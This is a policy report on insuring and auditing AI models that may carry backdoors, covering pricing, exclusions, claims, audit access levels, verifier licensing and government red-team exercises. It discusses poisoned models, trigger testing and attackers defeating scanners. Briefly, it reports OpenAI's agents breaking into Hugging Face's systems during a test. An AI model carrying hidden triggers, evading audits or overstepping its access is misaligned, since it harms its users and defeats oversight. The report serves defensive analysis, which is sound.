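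Testing a model helps an underwriter assess risk only if the test resembles the client's work. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that the usual benchmarks predict losses poorly. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) summarises its objections. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Many leading models also score near the maximum on older benchmarks, so the results barely distinguish one client's risk from another's. The tests also don't show whether a failure would affect many clients at once.

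Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test models with realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests when a model changes. This testing need not be expensive. One broad set of benchmarks cost just under $5,000 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though tests tailored to a client's business would probably cost more.

Insurers cannot get even this evidence if evaluators have no access to the model. Anthropic initially released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock of the broker Gallagher Re: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock fears that insurers will charge extra for the uncertainty. He is probably right about ordinary failures, since an insurer that cannot test a model has to guess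 its error rate. Access makes less difference for backdoors, which an evaluator could not rule out even with the weights.

### What the scores leave out

Gallagher Re also warns that a model can score highly and still fail in ways that are difficult to detect, according to Global Reinsurance. Backdoors are an extreme case. The poisoned agent that Hu and colleagues built did about as well on ordinary tasks as an unpoisoned one, so an insurer that based its premiums on those tasks would have charged about the same for both.

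In the examples above, the firm's expected loss is $110,000 a year, of which $100,000 comes from ordinary mistakes and $10,000 from a possible backdoor. The improved agent cuts the expected loss from mistakes to $50,000, but the loss from a backdoor stays at $10,000 unless the firm has reason to think the new version is less likely to have one. The underwriter should therefore estimate the two losses separately. Otherwise, an excellent test score might earn the client a discount on a risk that the test did not measure.

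With the most favourable figures for Microsoft's scanner, a clean scan would cut the second part from $10,000 to about $1,200. If the attacker had defeated the scanner, that part would stay at $10,000. The underwriter can't tell which figure is right.

Restricting the agent's access lowers the same expected loss to $200 without a scan, if the restrictions hold. The underwriter can check that they hold by asking an engineer to try a forbidden action, such as deleting a test file with the agent's account. Trout and colleagues' suggestion that insurers adjust prices for safeguards is therefore more useful for hidden behaviours than their proposal to use test scores.

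## Policy wording, pricing and claims

The wording of an insurance policy determines which AI losses the insurer has to pay for. An older policy may unintentionally cover damage from a backdoored model, a newer one may cover it explicitly, and many insurers now have permission to exclude all AI losses. Even if the policy covers the loss, the client could struggle to prove what its model did and why.

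### Silent cover

Suppose a coding assistant with a backdoor writes a security flaw into a shop's payment system, and thieves use it to steal customers' card details. The shop has a cyber policy that covers data theft but doesn't mention AI. The insurer would probably have to pay, since the policy covers the theft however the flaw got there. This is silent cover, which a policy may give for AI losses because it neither names nor excludes them.

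Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, meaning that policies neither expressly covered nor excluded it. Insurers haven't charged for this risk and often can't see how much of it they hold. Clients can't rely on the cover, because nobody wrote the policies with AI in mind and a court may have to decide what the wording means.

Which insurance policy applies largely depends on how the claimant describes the harm. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, calls this "classification risk". The stolen card details suggest a claim on the shop's cyber policy. If the shop sues the company that built its payment system, that company would claim on its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty products and services. If shareholders sue the shop's directors for using an unsafe model, the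 claim belongs under directors and officers insurance. Insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so part of the loss could fall outside all of them.

### Exclusions

An exclusion endorsement is an added clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for US insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered three endorsements that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to Fenwick, the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, such as libel. ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, so the definition includes every language model, whether or not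 it has a backdoor.

The ISO exclusion would probably make little difference to the shop, because insurers began removing digital losses from general liability policies long before generative AI. It would matter more if a backdoored agent controlled warehouse machinery and injured a visitor. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse to pay if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. The insurer would not need to find a backdoor, or even show that the client had used AI.

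In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses. An insurer with approval can add the exclusion to all, some or none of its policies, and AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The 80% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS says that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions but that nobody has a national map of the resulting gaps.

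A client therefore has to read its own policy in full, not just look for a clause headed "AI exclusion". Fenwick warns that insurers also narrow cover by changing definitions or the basic wording, and that a client may not notice these changes until it makes a claim.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The available products pay out for different reasons, so they would differ in how well they cover losses from a hidden behaviour.

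Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, guarantees a model's performance. The insurer and the client agree on an error rate, and the insurer pays if the model does worse. This suits a model that gradually becomes less accurate. But a backdoor that acted once in a million tasks could cause an enormous loss without noticeably changing the error rate, so the insurer might pay nothing.

Two specialist firms, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, advertise cover for model errors and failures by AI agents. This cover looks like a better fit because a client may only have to show that the agent did something harmful, not that somebody tampered with it.

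The insurer AXA XL names data poisoning in an endorsement it added to its cyber insurance in October 2024. According to CSIS, the endorsement covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, not users of outside services such as ChatGPT. If someone poisoned the training data of a hosted model, the endorsement would not cover the thousands of businesses using it. It is less clear whether the endorsement covers a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, so such a company should ask before buying whether the insurer would treat the model as the company's own.

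AXA XL has a reasonable motive for the restriction. A company that trains a model can tell an underwriter where the data came from and how it filtered the data, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't. However, the restriction makes cover easiest to get for companies that can already inspect their models.

### What the coverage matrix counts

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products name AI, six are older types of policy, and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public material whether the product was presented as covering the threat, was silent on it, excluded it or had no visible position. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still couldn't agree.

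Leung and colleagues found a position in 461 combinations, and in 243 of these (52.7%) the product claimed to cover the threat. They call this figure an upper bound because it overstates the cover a client could count on. They counted a threat as covered if the product's web page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions or exclusions that the page left out. They also counted general phrases such as "AI agent failure" as covering any threat that plausibly fitted.

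The choice of products also raises the figure, because more than half of them exist to cover AI. A matrix described by CSIS, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, instead covers eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and 14 AI risks, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Neither matrix weights products by how many businesses buy them or how much they pay.

Leung and colleagues, however, probably understate how much the ISO exclusion excludes. They marked it as excluding only the three threats that its published wording directly names, but note that a literal reading could exclude far more. They marked one of W. R. Berkley's exclusions as excluding 39 threats.

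In their appendix, insurers claim to cover data poisoning in eight products, which is close to the highest number for any threat. They claim to cover a compromised foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) in only four, while two products don't mention it and two exclude it. The same event can count as both. If someone poisons a developer's training data, the developer has suffered data poisoning, but its customers have received a compromised foundation model. A customer that sees "data poisoning" on a product page should check whose data the insurer means.

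No product has stated cover for missing provenance, which the appendix lists as the lack of an AI bill of materials, and two do not mention it. Missing paperwork is not itself a loss, so this gap is less serious than it looks. A home insurer doesn't compensate people for having no smoke alarm, but it may charge them more or refuse to cover them. An insurer could do the same for a model with no documented history.

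### Pricing one policy and a thousand

The pure premium is the part of an insurance price that covers expected losses, before costs and profit. If a client has a 0.01% chance of losing $1 million this year, the pure premium is $100, and if the chance is 1%, it is $10,000. An underwriter has little evidence for choosing either figure for a hidden behaviour. If the underwriter charged $1,000, the insurer would lose an average of $9,000 per policy each year if the true chance were 1%, and the client would pay ten times the pure premium if it were 0.01%.

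Now suppose the true chance is 0.1% and the insurer sells 1,000 of these policies. It should expect to pay $1 million a year on average, whether the losses are independent or all come from one shared model. But a bad year would be much worse with a shared model, because all 1,000 policies could pay out at once.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $1 million | $1 million |
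| Chance of a year with no losses | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of six or more losses | About 0.06% | 0.1%, and then all 1,000 clients lose $1 million |
| Money needed to pay every claim in 99.94% of years | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of holding that money, per policy | $400 | $80,000 |

The last row assumes that investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk. For $1 million of cover and a 0.1% chance of a loss, the insurer would then need about $1,400 per policy if losses were independent, but $81,000 if they all came from one model, which hardly anyone would pay. A large insurer could charge less, because the money it holds against hurricanes and fires can also back its AI policies, but it would still have to pay $1 billion in claims in the bad year. Accumulation can therefore make a risk uninsurable even if the underwriter knows the exact probability.

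Accumulation also stops the insurer from learning whether its estimate is right, because 1,000 clients who share one model provide no more evidence than one client. Suppose the insurer puts each client's yearly chance of a loss at 0.1%, and the true chance is 1%. If losses were independent, there would be ten on average in the first year, and the insurer would almost certainly notice its mistake. If all 1,000 clients shared one model, there would be a 99% chance of no losses that year and a 90% chance of none in ten years.

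Real cases would fall between these extremes, depending largely on the trigger. A date could set off a backdoor at every client on the same day, but a trigger tied to one company's name would harm only that company. The insurer doesn't know which kind it faces, but it can limit its losses by capping the number of clients it covers for each model. Splitting the 1,000 clients evenly among four models would keep the loss from any one backdoor to at most $250 million. This works only if the models are unrelated, and four separate products could all descend from the same base model.

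Trout and colleagues suggest adjusting premiums for accumulation risk but think the risk is currently low or manageable, mainly because insurers exclude it or set low limits. They note that most companies that build AI applications keep another developer's model ready as a backup. That helps during an obvious failure such as an outage, but a company wouldn't switch models because of a backdoor it hadn't noticed.

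They also argue that frequent replacement of AI systems reduces the danger from faults that lie hidden for years, as asbestos did. This is partly true of backdoors. Replacing a coding assistant removes its backdoor, unless the new model has inherited it, but any flawed code the old assistant wrote stays in use.

### Following a claim

There is no known insurance claim for a backdoored model, so this part relies on analysis rather than decided cases. Suppose a company's AI accounts agent pays 400 false invoices of $50,000 each, $20 million in total. The company suspects a backdoor and claims on a policy that covers failures by AI agents. In general, a policyholder has to show that its loss falls within the policy, and an insurer has to show that any exclusion it relies on applies.

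A company trying to find out whether a trigger made its agent pay false invoices has an advantage over a security reviewer, because it has inputs that produced the bad behaviour. If it kept the invoices, the agent's instructions and stored memory, and the exact version of the model, it can run them again. If every false invoice contained the same odd phrase, and the agent paid 95 out of 100 test invoices with the phrase and none without it, that would be strong evidence of a trigger. But if the company used a hosted model that the provider has since changed, the test may no longer work. Trout and colleagues add that an agent may have acted on a web page that has since changed or disappeared.

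Weaker effects, such as DeepSeek-R1's less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, are much harder to prove. On CrowdStrike's figures, about 19 of every 27 vulnerable programs would probably have been vulnerable anyway, so there is about a 30% chance that the mention of Tibet caused any particular flaw. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a company that lost money because of one such flaw would probably fail to prove that the mention of Tibet caused the flaw.

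**Did someone plant the behaviour?** The phrase on the invoices might be an instruction that tricks many models, in which case nobody needed to tamper with this one. The company can test this by giving the same invoices to other models. If only its own model pays them, a planted backdoor becomes more likely, but the model could still have learned the behaviour by accident. Training records might settle the question, if the developer keeps them and agrees to release them.

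A policy that covers any failure by an agent avoids this problem, but one that covers only data poisoning does not. Many standard cyber policies cover unauthorised access to a computer system. The agent used permissions the company had given it, so the insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. CSIS reports that a review of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their policies define "user". If a user has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

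**When did the loss happen?** Suppose someone poisoned the model in 2025, the company bought its policy in 2026, the agent paid the invoices in 2027, and the company discovered this in 2028. Some liability policies cover harm that occurs during the policy period. Claims-made policies cover claims made during that period, often only if the mistake behind the claim happened after an agreed date. If that date were 1 January 2026, the insurer could argue that the mistake was the poisoning in 2025 and refuse to pay. The company could reply that its policy concerns its own mistakes, and that it made none before installing the model. The two sides could avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance to date a loss from the first harmful action rather than the training.

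**How many losses were there?** Suppose the policy pays up to $5 million for each loss, after the client has paid the first $100,000. If the 400 payments count as separate losses, each is below $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss with a common cause, it pays $5 million. Courts have found such questions difficult, and billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify what links losses together, such as whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as one loss. For a backdoor, the policy could treat all actions caused by the same trigger as one loss, but the client would have to prove that the actions shared a trigger.

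**Did anyone act intentionally?** Insurance generally doesn't cover harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. That should not affect the company, which didn't know about the backdoor, but it could prevent a developer whose managers ordered the backdoor from using its liability insurance. If one employee planted it against the developer's wishes, the result would probably depend on whose intentions the policy treats as the developer's.

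If the insurer thinks a foreign government planted the backdoor, it may rely on a war exclusion to deny the claim. The best-known precedent involves conventional malware. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which several governments blamed on Russia, and its insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion. The courts ruled for Merck, including on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's supreme court was due to hear the case.

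Insurers have since added clearer exclusions for state attacks to cyber policies, so Merck's victory may not help a client with a newer policy. These exclusions matter for poisoned models because Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. But the insurer would have to show which state was responsible, and nobody can tell from a model's weights who altered them. The insurer would find it as hard to blame a government as the company would to prove a backdoor, because both would lack evidence.

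The company can improve its position in any later claim by keeping the model file, its hash, and logs of what the agent received and did. An insurer that wants to enforce its exclusions should require the same records.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the foundation models their clients build on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for business access to such models, so one defect could affect thousands of clients at once. Insurers cannot spread that risk across their clients, who have no control over it. If insurers excluded it, they could afford to cover failures that affect one client at a time, such as an agent that a company has set up badly.

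As the $81,000 premium shows, the insurer has a sound argument that it needs this exclusion to survive. But a backdoor in the supplied model is by definition a failure of that model, so the exclusion would remove most of the cover a client might want against hidden behaviours.

The client would then have to recover its loss from the developer, and contracts make this difficult. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says that other developers offer comparable terms. If the company with the false invoices had paid $200,000 in fees over that period, it could recover at most 1% of its $20 million loss. Developers' promises to protect customers against some copyright claims wouldn't cover this loss. The licence for a free open-weight model usually disclaims responsibility for faults.

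Large companies can absorb some losses, but a small business may not survive one. The exclusion moves risk from insurers to users without reducing the total. Insurers can't spread this risk, but users can't inspect the model and often can't afford the loss.

The exclusion may also be hard to enforce. Trout and colleagues accept that, without detailed logs, an insurer often can't tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from the client's own software. An investigator might have to run the original prompts on the underlying model alone, check any data used for fine-tuning, and review the documents the agent retrieved. If the client had used a copy of the model that a third party had fine-tuned, the insurer and client could also dispute whether the backdoor came from "upstream".

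A lower cap on payouts for these losses would be a reasonable compromise. If the insurer in the pricing example paid at most $50,000 per client for a failure of the shared model, its worst year would cost $50 million instead of $1 billion. Clients would have enough to investigate and repair the damage, but not to cover a large loss. Leung and colleagues expect such limits to be among the first signs that insurers are taking the problem seriously.

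### Pools and state backstops

Pools spread large losses across more companies than any one insurer covers. Leung and colleagues think groups of similar businesses might set up their own insurers first, paying for ordinary losses themselves and buying outside cover for severe ones. If hospitals did this and all used the same model, a backdoor could affect every member at once, so the pool would need money from outside the group.

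Trout and colleagues propose that the developers of leading models form a pool to insure one another against catastrophes. They base this on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear power companies jointly own. Each member would have a reason to check the others' safety, because it would share the cost of their failures. This could encourage better protection against poisoning and insiders. It would work less well for open-weight models, since anyone can alter one and pass it on without joining the pool.

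Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can define the disaster by measured wind speed, but Leung and colleagues say there is no accepted equivalent for AI. An outage or the withdrawal of a model would be easy to observe, but a backdoor might do damage for months before either happened. Investors would also know far less about the risk than the developers do. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

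For the largest losses, governments could promise to pay whatever private insurance does not. Trout and colleagues and CSIS both cite as a model the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs insurance for US nuclear power. After an accident, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. Under the same arrangement, insurers and the AI industry would split the $1 billion loss in the pricing example equally, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Trout and colleagues think private markets could bear losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

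Some people doubt that a government backstop is needed. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS answers that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because a promise of government money can make companies less careful even if the government never pays. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect. Making developers and insurers pay the first layers of any loss would reduce the problem.

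A backstop for AI would also be harder to run than the nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses everywhere have built models into their software. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. To attribute thousands of separate losses to one backdoor, that official would need investigators able to examine the model and its training records, and only the developer might have those records.

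## Ways to audit a release from outside

Auditors who work for regulators or the public usually depend on the developer for access, and most audits today give outsiders too little access to find a hidden conditional behaviour. The first US law that requires audits mainly has the auditor check whether the developer followed its own safety plan. Evaluators who work inside a developer, with the weights and training records, could find much more, but they couldn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviours either.

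### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

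Auditors with black-box access have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it lets auditors see how the real system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is a good argument for using black-box tests to find ordinary faults, but it is much weaker when auditors are looking for hidden triggers.

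An auditor with the weights can search with less guesswork. Software can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, then follow the changes that bring the model closer to misbehaving. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity instead of the input until the model misbehaves, for example by writing insecure code. Casper and colleagues think this method is better suited to finding backdoors than searching through inputs. But the altered activity may be something that no real input produces, so the auditor would still have to find out whether any real input triggers the behaviour.

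Later evidence is mixed on whether having a model's weights helps auditors. Microsoft's scanner needs them, but the white-box tools in AuditBench did no better on average than ordinary chat with the model.

With training records, an auditor can search the data for poisoned examples and get earlier versions of the model. The earlier versions are useful because several of the best scanning methods compare a model with a clean original, which developers usually have but outsiders rarely do. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the auditors who uncovered the planted objective in Marks and colleagues' experiment had both the weights and the training data, while the team that could only query the model failed.

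Access to staff and premises matters most when the developer is the suspect. An engineer may remember a change that nobody recorded, and an inspector can check for computers the developer didn't list.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

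| Level | Main access | Estimated cost | What could escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system through an API, plus some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with staff interviews and samples of data and logs | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training, and problems outside the samples |
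| 3, high | Years of white-box access, with the training data and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and premises by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They consider the other two infeasible for now, but think that with enough investment the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year.

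At the second level, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Without this check, a developer could submit a clean model and release a backdoored one. At the third level, they also account for the developer's computing power, to rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. Fine-tuning a model to plant a backdoor takes little computing and could easily fall below that size. Auditors would expect to notice fairly small hidden runs only at the fourth level.

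The levels mostly measure how sure an auditor can be that the developer is telling the truth. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned text could be honest and pass at any level. To find the poison, the auditor would still need a working scanner or data filter.

### Audits by invitation

Most outside audits that go beyond public information happen because the developer agrees to them. The developer and auditor sign a private contract, and the developer can influence the audit's timing, its scope and what the auditor publishes. These audits are quick to arrange and need no new law. They can catch a behaviour the developer didn't know about, because an innocent developer has good reason to help, but a developer that planted a backdoor can choose what to show the auditor.

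Invited auditors may also depend on the developer for money or equipment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the office of the California state senator Jerry McNerney. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire first-level audit to cost about that much, so a small non-profit could hardly do the work without the free credits.

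METR used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. If that family had a hidden tendency to overlook its own misconduct, the investigating model might have shared it. There is no sign that this happened, but auditors who use AI to read thousands of transcripts should run at least some of them through another developer's model. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

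### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period but answers to another organisation. Brundage and colleagues' third level describes a possible strong version, in which evaluators have access to all the models and the training data and can see major decisions as the company makes them.

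The main advantage of embedded evaluators against hidden behaviours is that they are present while the model is being developed. If someone tampers with the post-training data in March, an auditor who visits in June has to reconstruct events from the company's records. An embedded evaluator could scan every intermediate version, notice that something changed between two of them in March, and use the earlier one as the clean original for a comparison. The evaluator could also object if an executive changed the model the night before its release.

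This requires access to the weights and the authority to look anywhere. An evaluator who works on site but only queries finished models would learn little more than an invited auditor does.

Evaluators who spend years in a company may come to share its views or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and at the third level they want someone other than the developer to pay. Neither measure helps if the company ends the arrangement, as it can when the arrangement rests on a voluntary pledge.

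The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it too is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported.

### Licensed verifiers

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. The state would decide which harms to prevent, and the verifiers would work out the technical tests. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored CSIS's report.

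In June 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to use them, and one that passes gets evidence that carries defined weight if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further. For harms in the category that a verifier checked, courts would presume that the company was not liable unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of misconduct by the company, such as lying to the verifier.

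A legal presumption in favour of developers whose models are certified could be a problem for victims of a backdoor. If a verifier certified that a coding assistant writes secure code, but it wrote insecure code only for one bank, the bank would have to overcome the presumption. Any evidence of misconduct would be in the developer's training records. A legislature could avoid this problem by withholding the presumption unless the verifier had examined the model's weights and those records.

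A draft bill in Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year in funding, would license the verifiers and could order extra audits after a serious incident. Developers would have to hand over unredacted materials. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, possibly including the one in Illinois.

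The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around among rating agencies for favourable ratings of their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a state could revoke a verifier's licence, a form of supervision the rating agencies did not face, and that the Connecticut and Ohio texts bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But with five licensed verifiers, a developer could still pick the most lenient one. The state could prevent that by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy on developers.

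A licence also doesn't determine what a verifier looks for. CSIS's main example of a standard verifiers could use is AIUC-1, but a backdoored model can pass its tests.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois requires annual audits, which California and New York do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law was signed in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. A developer that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

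Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with only one section, which requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders, which is the closest the section comes to addressing model integrity. For example, if a developer promised that two people would approve every change to the weights, and one engineer made changes alone, the auditor should report it.

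But no provision requires the auditor to test or scan a model. The plan does not have to include protection against poisoned training data. If senior managers ordered a backdoor, the modification would arguably be authorised.

The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a developer that knew about a backdoor and denied it. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A backdoored assistant that leaves a flaw in a bank's software might not meet this definition, since human thieves would carry out the attack.

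The rules on the auditor's access and independence are stronger than those on what the audit must cover. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Illinois therefore does set standards for auditors' independence, contrary to what CSIS says, though CSIS is right that the state doesn't license auditors. A determined auditor could argue that checking the protection of weights requires comparing the released model's hash with that of the version the company approved. This would expose a swap between approval and release, but not a backdoor already in the approved version.

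### California and the European Union

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Senator McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called this the first framework of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted its pilot three months earlier. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. California's laws deal with who may audit, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor.

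The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit. One checks whether a model complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The first would cover a backdoor only if it broke a state law. The second could cover model integrity properly if someone wrote a standard for it that required scanning weights and checking training records.

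Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents don't settle whether the developer complies or when there may be a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Such an evaluation could go much deeper than an Illinois audit. But the Commission would normally need a reason to start one, and a well-hidden behaviour wouldn't provide a reason until it caused harm.

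### Government teams that plant backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay specialist security firms to try to poison models at leading developers. The firms would work on isolated copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions to train. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages each round. This would show how strong the defences need to be for the developer to reliably catch the attack. Intelligence agencies would separately test whether they could break into the developer's systems.

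One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a similar plan, with a $250 million pilot. A new AI Security Office, led jointly by the defence and commerce departments, would hire some teams to attack developers' data and training, and others to build defences. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside contractors. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $250 million would pay for roughly 400 to 800 first-level audits.

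Unlike those audits, the exercises could measure a detection rate for realistic models. If a government team gave auditors 20 models with planted backdoors and 20 clean ones, and the auditors flagged 12 of the backdoored models and 3 of the clean ones, the detection rate would be 60% and the false-alarm rate 15%. With so few models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even so, security reviewers and underwriters could use these figures to decide how much a clean audit should reassure them. They now have to rely on scanner developers' results, which mostly come from backdoors the developers made themselves.

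But they would need to see the figures. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results so that attackers can't learn from them, and to share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. The government could probably publish detection rates without describing the attacks.

Exercises like these would also leave out an important attack, the poisoning of pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test it because the poison has to survive all the later stages of training. The exercises also show how well a developer and its auditors perform, not whether any released model has a backdoor.

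The Foundation for American Innovation has a more basic objection to evaluators from the executive branch. An agency with deep access to check a model can also use that access to influence it, and developers depend on the same government for contracts and export licences. The foundation wants Congress to assign the audits to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body. It says developers could then truthfully tell officials who pressure them that nobody can insert a backdoor without detection. No auditor can guarantee this, but a good chance of detection might still deter an official who has a lot to lose.

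### Incident databases and shared warnings

CSIS recommends an AI incident database at NIST, modelled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. That system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. The reports contain no identifying details, and pilots who file them get some protection from penalties. Companies would report routine AI failures voluntarily, but a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

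A database of incident reports could show that scattered failures have a common cause, though only after a backdoor has done some harm. Suppose 40 companies each report one strange payment by an AI agent. Each might treat its own case as a bug. If one model had 30% of the market, investigators would expect about 12 of the 40 to be running it. If 38 were, they would have good reason to look for a trigger. The comparison requires reports that identify the exact model, preferably by its hash, and data on how widely companies use each model.

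Reports of ordinary AI mistakes, such as a model inventing a medical code, are no use to attackers, which is why CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software vulnerabilities. But anyone who reads a report describing a working trigger can learn how to set off the backdoor at every other company that uses the model. The database would have to treat triggers as security researchers treat unpatched flaws, warning the developer and affected users first and publishing the details later.

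Banerjee and Aarne's proposed information-sharing centre would suit such reports better. Its members would be the leading developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. A developer that found poisoned documents in its data could warn the others to search for them, and the agencies could say who was behind an attack. Developers might hesitate to share this with competitors, so Banerjee and Aarne want the government to protect them from antitrust claims. But buyers and insurers would not be members, so they would still need the public database.

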